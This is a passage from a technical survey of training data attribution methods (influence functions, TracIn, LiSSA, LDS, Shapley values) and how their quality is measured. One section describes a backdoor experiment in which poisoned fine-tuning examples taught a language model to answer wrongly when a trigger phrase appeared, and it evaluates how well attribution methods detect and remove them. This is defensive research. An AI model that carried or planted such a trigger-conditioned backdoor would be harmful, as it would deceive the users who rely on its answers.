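The soft margin always rises when the loss falls, so the two give the same order. Loss and logit put about 30% of pairs in opposite orders. The one-step and inverse-Hessian rankings are almost unrelated overall, but their top 5% share 38% of their images, compared with 5% by chance. The rankings therefore conflict less at the top than τ suggests.

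The type of intervention mattered least. If the training loss is an average over the 20,000 images, adding 0.1 to one image's weight is like adding 2,000 copies of it, and even the ranking for that change stayed fairly close to the ranking for removal.

Li and colleagues then compared each of the usual formulas with the exact result it approximates. Grad-Dot assumes that behaviour changes linearly with the parameters, so its ranking diverged from the exact one-step ranking as the step grew. The exception was the logit, which is a linear function of the parameters in logistic regression. The inverse-Hessian ranking likewise diverged from the exact result of re-optimisation as the extra weight grew. Both errors shrink as the change gets smaller, but the one-step and inverse-Hessian rankings still conflict, because the two formulas differ even for an infinitely small change.

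A small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 gave similar results for the behaviour measure and the training process. But the rankings from removing images and from giving them extra weight were unrelated, with a τ of −0.05 for a weight of 0.001. The signs of the effects agreed for only 5% of images, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Li and colleagues attribute this to the different intervention, but that can't easily explain why the signs were almost always opposite. More likely, the network hadn't finished training. Further training would then change a prediction in the same direction whether the researchers removed an image or gave it more weight. Because they reverse the sign for removal, this shared change would look like opposite influences.

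### How the behaviour measure picks the winner

Exact answers aren't available for larger networks, so Li and colleagues tested the choice of behaviour measure on practical tasks. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, a fifth of them with wrong labels. Each method ranked the training images by how much they harmed predictions on 5,000 separate query photographs with verified labels. The table shows the AUPRC for finding the wrong labels, where a random ranking scores 0.198. LiSSA is a version of influence functions that approximates the inverse Hessian by repeated corrections.

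| Method | Loss | Logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.401 | 0.345 | 0.402 |
| TracIn | 0.349 | 0.602 | 0.468 |
| LiSSA | 0.535 | 0.421 | 0.587 |

LiSSA scores highest with the loss and the margin, and TracIn scores highest with the logit. A benchmark that used only the loss would rank TracIn last of the three, even though its score with the logit is the highest in the table. Gradient similarity with the logit has the lowest AUPRC, yet 99.5% of the images in the top 1% of its ranking were mislabelled.

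On ResNet-18, TracIn and LiSSA swapped ranks when the measure was switched from loss to logit, at all five noise levels from 5% to 40% wrong labels. On three other networks, which trained for longer, TracIn ranked above LiSSA with every measure. But on all four networks, switching from loss to logit helped TracIn and hurt LiSSA, for reasons that are unclear.

The choice of logit, loss or margin also affected accuracy after cleaning. Removing the top tenth of TracIn's ranking and retraining raised ResNet-18's accuracy by 3.2 points when TracIn used the logit, but only 1.1 points when it used the loss. LiSSA's best result was a gain of 2.2 points, using the margin.

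Li and colleagues found a sharper contrast in a language model, Qwen3-8B, which they fine-tuned on 5,000 science questions, each with an explanation and an answer. The answer was wrong in 500 examples, and the explanation came from a different question in another 500. Four gradient-based methods found the wrong answers with an AUPRC of 0.64 to 0.94 when the behaviour measure was the logit or margin of the answer, but 0.11 to 0.13, barely above chance, when it was the loss on the explanation. The pattern reversed for the mismatched explanations, where gradient similarity scored 0.596 with the explanation loss and 0.242 with the answer margin. Two other language models showed the same reversal.

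In a third test, 500 poisoned examples taught the model to answer wrongly when a trigger phrase appeared in a particular context. TracIn had an AUPRC of 0.481 when it used the loss on the whole response, no better than the 0.492 for representation similarity, but 0.872 when it used the answer's logit. Retraining without its top 500 examples cut the attack's success rate from 81% to 5%, the same as retraining without all 500 poisoned examples, even though TracIn had found only 84% of them.

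Representation similarity also improved when Li and colleagues combined each similarity score with information about how the training example would change the model's output and which change in output the query was about. On the science questions, its AUPRC for wrong answers rose from 0.100 to 0.984, although it reached only 0.320 with hidden states from the last layer. The hidden states already contained enough information to find these examples, but the plain similarity score didn't include how each example would change the output.

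None of these tests measures how accurately each ranking estimates the quantity it is meant to estimate. A perfect estimate of influence on the loss might be worse at finding wrong labels than a rough estimate of influence on the logit.

### What influence functions approximate in a neural network

Influence functions predict leave-one-out retraining well for logistic regression and badly for neural networks. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divide the discrepancy into five parts:

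1. **Warm-start gap.** Retraining starts from random parameters, whereas influence functions describe a change that starts from the trained model. A network has many good solutions, so the two starting points can lead to different ones.
2. **Proximity gap.** Damping penalises movement away from the trained parameters.
3. **Non-convergence gap.** Developers usually stop before the loss reaches its minimum. Further optimisation without an example then mixes the effect of the missing example with that of extra training.
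4. **Linearisation error.** The formula treats the model's response as a straight line.
5. **Solver error.** Practical methods only approximate the product with the inverse Hessian.

Bae and colleagues call the first three "gaps" because they change the question, while the last two are real errors. They then define a target that already includes the three gaps. Let $o_\theta(x)$ be the model's output for input $x$, and let $\theta^*$ be the trained parameters, whether or not training had finished. To imitate the deletion of $z_i$, they minimise

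$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}D_j\big(o_\theta(x_j),\,o_{\theta^*}(x_j)\big)\;-\;\frac1n L(z_i;\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2$$

The first term penalises changes in the model's predictions on the training data. $D_j$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far a loss function lies above its straight-line approximation. If $\ell_j(u)$ is the loss for output $u$ on example $j$, then

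$$D_j(u,v)=\ell_j(u)-\ell_j(v)-\nabla \ell_j(v)\cdot(u-v)$$

For squared error, this is $(u-v)^2$, so the model's old prediction replaces the original label. The second term raises the loss on the deleted example, and the third is the damping penalty. Without the second term, the trained parameters would already be optimal, so extra training alone would not change them.

Bae and colleagues call the result the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It describes a trained model that partly forgets one example while changing its other predictions as little as possible. For networks trained on handwritten digits, the team deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time. The table gives the rank correlation between the influence-function estimates and the measured changes in test loss.

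| Network | Retraining from random parameters | Retraining from the trained model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Correlations over 20 examples are imprecise, but the difference between the first and last columns is large for every network. When Bae and colleagues measured the five parts by how much each changed the networks' outputs, for most networks the two errors were at most a tenth the size of the gaps. A better solver would therefore do little to improve predictions of leave-one-out retraining.

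This result applies to deleting a single example. Linearisation error rose sharply as more examples were removed, so it may matter much more for LDS, which removes half the data. Damping also changes how the discrepancy is divided, because a larger value reduces both errors but widens the proximity gap.

Whether the PBRF is a useful target depends on the purpose. Bae and colleagues argue that it works for finding influential or mislabelled examples. But it doesn't show what a model would have been like without training on a publisher's books. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which applied the method to models of up to 52 billion parameters, also interprets its scores as approximations of the PBRF. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), a study of how groups of examples act together, uses the PBRF instead of retraining as its reference, so its accuracy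 figures can't be compared with those from removal tests.

### When chance outweighs the missing example

Bae and colleagues retrained once for each deleted example, so chance also affects their comparison with retraining. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured how much chance matters in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*. They trained small image classifiers with and without each training image, ten times each, and took the last five checkpoints of every run. Then they tested whether they could distinguish each training image's effect on each test image from the variation between models.

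With different random starting parameters, the average p-value for a training image's influence was 0.331 for 150 handwritten digits and 0.692 for 500 CIFAR-10 images. P-values average 0.5 when there is no effect, so a typical CIFAR-10 image had no detectable influence. When only the order of the training data varied, the average for the digits fell to 0.025, so most of the noise there came from the starting parameters. A larger transformer had an average of 0.786 on the digits, even with fixed starting parameters.

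Gradient cosine was much more stable than the effect it is supposed to estimate. Its average p-value on the digits was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for leave-one-out retraining. Nguyen and colleagues call this overconfident, because a score can stay nearly the same across runs while the real effect varies. They found a few pairs of training and test images with a consistent effect, and recommend trusting attribution scores only for such pairs.

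A high p-value can also mean that there were too few runs to detect a small effect. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give a formula for how much this lowers a correlation. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between a method's forecasts and the average output over infinitely many runs, and let $R$ be the number of runs in the actual test. Then the expected result is about

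$$\rho_R=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\nu/R}}$$

where $\nu$ is the variance between runs on the same data divided by the variance that comes from changing the data.

Suppose the true leave-one-out effects have a standard deviation of 0.01, while outputs have a standard deviation of 0.1 from run to run. Then $\nu=100$. Even a perfect method would have a correlation of only 0.10 with effects measured from one run per deleted example, and reaching 0.90 would take about 430 runs per example.

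In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) studied a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. The correlation between predicted and actual leave-one-out effects was near zero with single runs and approached 0.9 when they averaged over hundreds of runs. They used unrolled differentiation, which follows the whole training run as *MAGIC* does, so the result doesn't prove that influence functions would do equally well. But it shows that a good method can have a leave-one-out correlation near zero when the reference is noisy. The *dattri* benchmark found that no method beat chance on this metric for neural networks, but it trained about one model per deleted example, so its results are weak evidence against the methods.

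Noise matters less when a test removes more data, because the effects are larger. Vary and colleagues estimated $\nu$ for three common LDS benchmarks. The last two columns show the results of their formula for a method with perfect forecasts.

| Benchmark | $\nu$ | Expected score, one run per subset | Expected score, five runs per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
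| QNLI (question answering), BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia text), GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

An LDS of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 is therefore a better result than it seems, and scores from different benchmarks aren't comparable. Within one benchmark, this noise shouldn't often change the order of methods, because for a given query it lowers every method's expected score by the same factor. But it also brings the scores closer together, so with few subsets, two similar methods can swap places by chance. Vary and colleagues recommend estimating the noise from a few runs per subset and correcting for it. With this correction, two runs per subset were enough to reproduce the usual five-run LDS, using between a fifth and half as many training runs in total.

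Noise in the attribution scores themselves is different because some methods have much more of it than others. It is estimation error, and averaging over several models reduces it. TRAK is an extreme case. Its LDS on two-class CIFAR-10 rose more than fivefold when Park and colleagues averaged over 100 models. If averaging out noise explains the whole gain, the same kind of formula implies that the noise in one model's forecasts had about 39 times the variance of the signal. A comparison between single-model TRAK and a less noisy method is therefore weak evidence of how the two would rank after averaging.

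### Typical models and particular models

Averaging over many runs removes noise from the reference, but people don't always want to know the average. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose explaining the whole distribution of retrained models. Removing an example could change the average output, the spread of outputs between runs, or the shape of the distribution. They measure the overall change by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one set of outputs must move to match the other.

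In a toy regression, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing the point next to it changed the average only modestly but made the retrained models' predictions differ sharply from one another. A method that measures only changes in the average would miss the second point.

The researchers also took two small networks and removed 20 random subsets of the training data, one at a time, each a tenth of the total. They retrained 50 times after each removal and ranked the removals by their measured effects. Rankings by average and by Wasserstein distance were similar, though they shared only about half of their top 10%. Rankings by average and by spread shared 8% of their top 10% for one network and 11% for the other, about what chance would give. These figures are coarse because the top 10% of 20 removals is only two. But the rankings come from retraining, so errors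 in an attribution method can't explain why they differ.

LDS measures only the change in the average, so it couldn't detect that most of the methods in the study failed to predict changes in the spread. It also isn't affected by the scale of the forecasts. Correcting their scale therefore didn't change EK-FAC's LDS score, but slightly improved its score on the Wasserstein version.

Tailor and colleagues also score examples by uncertainty, but they compute it from a linear approximation around one trained model rather than from a set of retrained models. In their regression version, the score doesn't depend on the training labels. There is no reason to expect their ranking to match one based on the spread between runs.

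*MAGIC* goes the other way and explains one particular run. Its creators divide the expected squared error of a forecast $\hat f$ into two parts:

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb E[f]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(f)$$

A better method can reduce the first part, but the second comes from the randomness of training and is the same for every method. Fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data eliminates the second part, which helps explain *MAGIC*'s near-perfect LDS. On the language model Gemma-2B, the older methods did no better than chance in the same test.

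Some of that gap may arise because TRAK averages over models to estimate typical behaviour, while the test measures a single run. Perfect forecasts for many individual runs can be averaged into a perfect forecast of typical behaviour, but the individual forecasts can't be recovered from that average. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, makes the same distinction and adds that data has more influence when the model sees it later. Averaging over runs with reshuffled data removes this effect, although it may be what explains a particular model's answer.

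When a model's behaviour affects the data it learns from next, changing one example can also change later examples, as *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out. A method that treats the recorded data as fixed leaves out that part of the effect, however accurate its gradients are.

### What a better estimator would settle

If every method computed its own quantity exactly and the reference came from unlimited training runs, some of the disagreements in the literature would disappear.

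| Disagreement | Main source | Would better estimates remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| K-FAC and the full Hessian differ on LDS | Estimation error | Yes |
| TRAK does badly with one model and well with 100 | Noise in the scores | Yes, averaging is enough |
| No method predicts leave-one-out effects in neural networks | Noise in the reference, and the gaps between the PBRF and retraining | Not alone; the test also needs far more runs |
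| BM25 finds stated facts, while gradient methods find examples whose removal matters | Different questions | No, though log-odds gradients narrowed the gap |
| One-step and inverse-Hessian rankings are nearly unrelated | Different training processes | No |
| Some examples change the average output and others the spread | Different behaviour measures | No |

The reversal between TracIn and LiSSA on mislabelled images is harder to explain. The switch from loss to logit changed the quantity being measured, but the two methods also assume different training processes, and both are rough approximations in a network like ResNet-18. Without exact influence values for that network, we can't tell how much of their disagreement a better estimator would remove.

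For some training procedures, even the best estimator would fail. If a small change in one example's weight makes the output vary erratically, no sum of fixed scores can predict the result. The *MAGIC* paper notes that many standard training routines behave this way and need changes before its method works.

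## Can there be one measure of attribution quality?

Even exact influence values can rank the same examples differently, so better estimators alone won't produce a single measure of quality. In their survey, Deng and colleagues list accurate counterfactual predictions, usefulness in practical tasks and computational efficiency as separate criteria. Some researchers treat counterfactual accuracy as the real standard and other tests as substitutes for it. Others think quality depends on how the scores will be used. The criteria may also come to agree as models and methods improve.

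### Prediction as the standard

The case for counterfactual prediction is that it tests the effect of training data on a model, which is what attribution scores are supposed to measure. Park and colleagues designed LDS on this principle, and *FrED* (2026), which uses knowledge graphs to estimate data influence, describes LDS as a way to turn evaluation into a prediction task. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* also treats causal influence, not shared wording, as the goal. The software library *Bergson* (2026) includes LDS for models small enough to retrain hundreds of times. For larger models, it offers a proxy test of retrieving invented facts, scored by MRR and recall.

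On this view, a method gets no credit for finding a document that looks relevant but changed nothing. However, "counterfactual prediction" can refer to several quantities. Even LDS requires choosing a subset size, a behaviour measure and a training process. *LoRIF* trains on random halves of the data, while *MAGIC* got its near-perfect score by leaving out only 1%. In the example with two copies of one fact, changing the subset size alone reversed the ranking.

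A defender of this position could reply that the subset size, behaviour measure and training process should match the decision someone has to make. That seems right, but then the best metric depends on the decision.

### Quality relative to a use

Jiao and colleagues built *DATE-LM* around tasks developers already do, such as choosing training data and filtering out unsafe examples. They argue that LDS can't fully measure usefulness and requires too much retraining for large models. No method in their benchmark performed best on every task. Li and colleagues start from theory but give similar advice. They want researchers to state which influence they are estimating, try several behaviour measures suited to the task and, where possible, confirm the results by removing examples and retraining.

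The main objection is that a method can succeed at a task without measuring any effect on the model. In *DATE-LM*, Wildguard was usually the best detector of unsafe conversations, and a classifier of educational value was among the best at choosing web documents, although neither used the model under study. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that such results raise the question of when attribution is necessary. The objection matters if a developer takes a good detection score as evidence of what the model learned from, but not if the developer only wants a clean dataset.

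Li and colleagues' backdoor experiment shows that a detection score can be misleading. Representation similarity found the poisoned examples about as well as TracIn did with the loss on the whole response, though the comparison is approximate because the AUPRCs varied a lot over three training runs. The training set also contained harmless examples, which had the same trigger phrase in other contexts and correct answers. Representation similarity flagged 21% of these, about twice the rate for random selection, so it seems to have picked up both the phrase and the attack. TracIn flagged 3% of the harmless examples with the whole-response loss and only 0.1% with the answer's logit.

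Li and colleagues found that methods that detected more of the poison generally also picked examples whose removal weakened the attack more. But in *DATE-LM*, the method that was best at detection wasn't the best at choosing which examples to remove. Detection can therefore be a reasonable substitute for a removal test on one dataset and a poor one on another, and retraining is the only way to find out which it is.

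### Will the metrics come to agree?

Several results suggest that at least some metrics are converging. TrackStar found more supporting passages for Chang and colleagues' larger models, and Yu and colleagues' log-odds gradients improved both retrieval and removal results. *LoRIF* finds that LDS and the tail-patch score mostly favour the same methods, and concludes that methods that rank the whole dataset well also tend to put good examples at the top.

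A single method can also perform best on very different tests. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents FreeShap, which estimates Shapley values (a way of dividing credit, explained below) without repeated fine-tuning. FreeShap did better than other methods at attribution, data removal, data selection and finding wrong labels. These tests may still rank the other methods differently.

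The evidence for convergence is strongest among metrics that involve changing the training, and much weaker for textual support. In Yu and colleagues' test, removing every labelled example had a small effect. A better attribution method wouldn't change that, though a larger model or different training data might.

### Do the methods agree with one another?

Researchers have also compared the methods' scores directly, rather than their performance on a task. In an early study, *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) tested whether similarity scores, which take little compute, could replace influence functions, which they considered arguably the most principled method. On BERT, a language model common at the time, some gradient methods correlated strongly with methods that used the Hessian and took more compute, but similarity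 scores correlated only modestly with gradient scores.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, made a much larger comparison. They fine-tuned seven language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five tasks, and compared 12 methods on 1,000 random training documents for each model and task. The methods were based on gradients (including a Hessian-based method), the model's hidden states, separate embedding models, or word overlap.

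Rank correlation was only moderate within families, low between them, and negligible between gradient and embedding methods. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method ranked higher. For each query, they took 2,000 random pairs of documents and fitted a logistic regression to most of them, with the difference between the first method's scores for the two documents as its only input. On the remaining pairs, where chance accuracy is 0.5, accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only when both methods came from the same family. The only pairings from different families to exceed 0.65 were of word overlap with embeddings.

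Methods within a family did not always agree either. On general instruction data, accuracy between the Hessian-based method and gradients rescaled as in LESS was only 0.56.

One result is puzzling. Gradient similarity and the Hessian-based method had negligible rank correlation, yet each predicted the other's choices well. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that two methods can agree on which of two documents matters more without agreeing on the full ranking. But Kendall's τ, one of their measures of rank correlation, is itself a count of agreements over pairs. A regression with a single input can do little more than keep the first method's order or reverse it, so its accuracy for a query should be about

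$$\frac{1+|\tau|}{2}$$

An accuracy of 0.75 therefore corresponds to a τ of either 0.5 or −0.5. If both measures used the same scores, an average τ near zero means the two methods gave similar orders in some cases and nearly opposite orders in others. That would be a serious disagreement, because a document that supports an answer under one method would count against it under the other. A fixed difference in sign convention can't explain it, since that would make the average τ strongly negative.

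The pattern of agreement was similar across all seven models, with no sign that the families converge between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Schoenegger and Roth infer that the families capture distinct notions of influence that overlap only partly. This fits the different training processes behind the formulas, but their experiment can't establish it. They didn't retrain any models to measure the true effects, so they can't rule out that some families are estimating the same quantity badly. In a random sample of 1,000 documents, most also have little to do with any given query, and their order may be mostly noise. The families might agree more about the few documents that matter.

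Schoenegger and Roth also looked at examples of agreement and disagreement. BM25 often matched documents because they shared a prompt template, such as an instruction to answer as a particular kind of person. The gradient, hidden-state and embedding methods sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with answers about when a model's knowledge ends. Both teach the model a fixed kind of reply, though they have no topic in common.

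Worledge and colleagues recommend that when a fast method makes a shortlist for a slower one, both should come from the same family. This is often impractical for influence methods, because computing gradients for a whole corpus takes too much compute. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, for example, used word overlap to choose which documents to score. Worledge and colleagues point out that every document chosen this way was already related to the query in meaning. Such a shortlist makes influence and textual support look more alike than they are.

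### One function behind many scores

Another way to unify the metrics is to start from the full relation between training data and behaviour, and to treat attribution scores as summaries of it. For a training set $N$ and a subset $S$, let

$$v(S)=\mathbb E\left[f(q;\theta^*(S))\right]$$

be the average behaviour of models trained on $S$. Heidari and colleagues try to learn this function with their tensor datamodels, and they show how several familiar scores follow from it. Suppose each example other than $z_i$ is in the training set independently with probability $t$. The average effect of adding $z_i$ is then

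$$g_i(t)=\mathbb E\left[v(S\cup\{z_i\})-v(S)\right]$$

At $t=1$, this is the leave-one-out effect. At $t=\tfrac12$, it is the Banzhaf value, which averages the example's effect over all subsets of the other data with equal weight. The average of $g_i(t)$ over $t$ from 0 to 1 is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. Cherian notes in *Data Attribution* that an example that never makes a difference gets a Shapley value of zero, and that two examples that always make the same difference get equal values. The Shapley values of all examples also add up to the total effect of training on the data.

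Datamodels fit the same scheme. Saunshi and colleagues showed that if the random subsets include each example with probability $p$, a linear datamodel fitted without a penalty gives $z_i$ the weight $g_i(p)$. The effect of removing a group $T$ also follows directly from the function $v$, as $v(N)-v(N\setminus T)$.

Two simple cases show how much a summary can leave out. If a model answers correctly only when it has seen all five documents in a chain of reasoning, $g_i(t)$ is $t^4$ for each document. If instead the five documents state the same fact and any one of them is enough, $g_i(t)$ is $(1-t)^4$ for each.

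| Quantity | All five needed | Any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 1 | 0 |
| Datamodel weight, 90% subsets | 0.66 | 0.0001 |
| Datamodel weight, random halves (Banzhaf value) | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Shapley value | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Effect of removing any four | 1 | 0 |
| Effect of removing all five | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley and Banzhaf values are the same in both cases. But a developer who wants to stop the model giving this answer has to remove only one document in the first case and all five in the second. *Bergson* says that computing Shapley values would in principle solve data attribution exactly. Doing so would settle how to divide credit among the documents, but not which of them to remove.

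Exact scores can even leave LDS undefined. In an example from Heidari and colleagues, a model succeeds if its training data include at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. Every group has a Shapley value of 1/4, so the forecast for any two groups is 1/2. Only four of the six possible pairs succeed, but LDS is a correlation, which is undefined when every forecast is the same. No other scores for the groups would order the pairs correctly either. The forecasts for {1,2} and {3,4}, which fail, always have the same total as those for {1,3} and {2,4}, which succeed, so the failing pairs can't both have lower forecasts than the successful ones.

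The same loss of information appeared in an experiment with eight groups of training data. One nonlinear datamodel's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.738 with retraining results. When Heidari and colleagues replaced those predictions with sums of the datamodel's Shapley values, the correlation fell to 0.386. They conclude that LDS alone isn't a sufficient measure of a nonlinear datamodel.

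Even when researchers agree on the function, the best estimator depends on which summary of it they need. Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned a news classifier on all 256 combinations of eight groups, for six model settings and three random seeds, which took 4,608 training runs. They gave each estimator only 128 of the 256 results. For Banzhaf values, the tensor train had a typical relative error of 0.163, compared with 0.226 for a method designed to estimate them. For Shapley values, the tensor train's error was 0.329, much worse than the 0.123 of KernelSHAP, a specialised method.

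### What the function leaves out

The function $v$ covers adding and removing data for one behaviour measure and one training process, and changing either gives a different function. $v$ also can't represent counting an example twice. The ICML tutorial *Data Attribution at Scale* uses a broader framework called weighted refitting, in which each example has a weight and the model is a function of all the weights. Subsets are the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1, and influence functions describe small changes to the weights around 1. The tail-patch score still doesn't fit, because it measures the effect of one more training step on a finished model.

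Textual support can't be derived from $v$. The input to $v$ is a list of which documents are present, and two documents can have identical effects even if only one states the fact. Textual support also doesn't depend on which model gave the answer, whereas $v$ usually does. Worledge and colleagues propose comparing the meaning of a model's answers before and after retraining, which brings textual judgement into the behaviour measure but doesn't check whether the training document supports the answers.

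Similarly, $v$ does not include records of which labels were corrupted, because whether someone mislabelled an image is a fact about how the dataset was made. An unusual but correctly labelled image may do more harm than a mislabelled one, which the model may ignore. Someone could use $v$ to find harmful examples, but would need other evidence to tell which of them are errors.

### Which metric fits which use?

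No single metric covers all the common uses, but it is often clear which one to start with. The next table splits crediting sources into two uses, because citing a source and paying its author require different evidence.

| Use | Main metric | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Citing evidence for a claim | MRR or recall against documents that support it | Errors in the labels |
| Paying contributors | Accuracy of the estimated share or removal effect for each contributor's whole body of work | Similar results when someone repeats the attribution |
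| Debugging a behaviour | Removal test with a measure that captures the behaviour | Random removals, and effects on other behaviours |
| Cleaning data | AUPRC for finding errors; performance after retraining if the goal is a better model | Harmless examples that resemble the bad ones |
| Predicting a retrain | LDS, or prediction error, for the kind of removal planned | Size of the predicted change, and variation between runs |

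Payment requires a causal method, but citation doesn't, and a good search engine may be the best tool for citation. Worledge and colleagues point out that a payment scheme has to find all the influential sources, not only the first few, and give consistent results when rerun. Shapley values suit payment better than leave-one-out effects, which would result in no payment for any of five interchangeable documents. Shapley values can't distinguish the two cases in the earlier table, but that matters little here because equal shares seem fair in both. One weakness is that a contributor could collect several shares by submitting the same document under several names.

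For debugging, the two cases are completely different because a developer needs to know which group of examples to remove. The behaviour measure matters as much as the method, as shown by the gap between TracIn's results with response loss and with the answer's logit. Influence alone may also not be enough. When a model's answers contain misinformation, for example, Worledge and colleagues note that a developer needs to know which influential documents state the false claim. For memorisation, they similarly suggest looking for documents that both match the output exactly and strongly influence it.

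A label-based score is enough for cleaning if someone will correct or delete every error. If there is only time to deal with a few hundred examples, the developer should know which ones do the most damage, and finding that out requires retraining. In either case, the test set should include harmless lookalikes, such as refusals or innocent uses of a trigger phrase, because without them similarity scores can look better than they are.

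LDS comes closest to measuring how well a method predicts the effect of retraining, provided the test resembles the planned change. Heidari and colleagues also measure prediction error, because a method could rank ten possible removals correctly and still be wrong about whether any of them would noticeably change the model.
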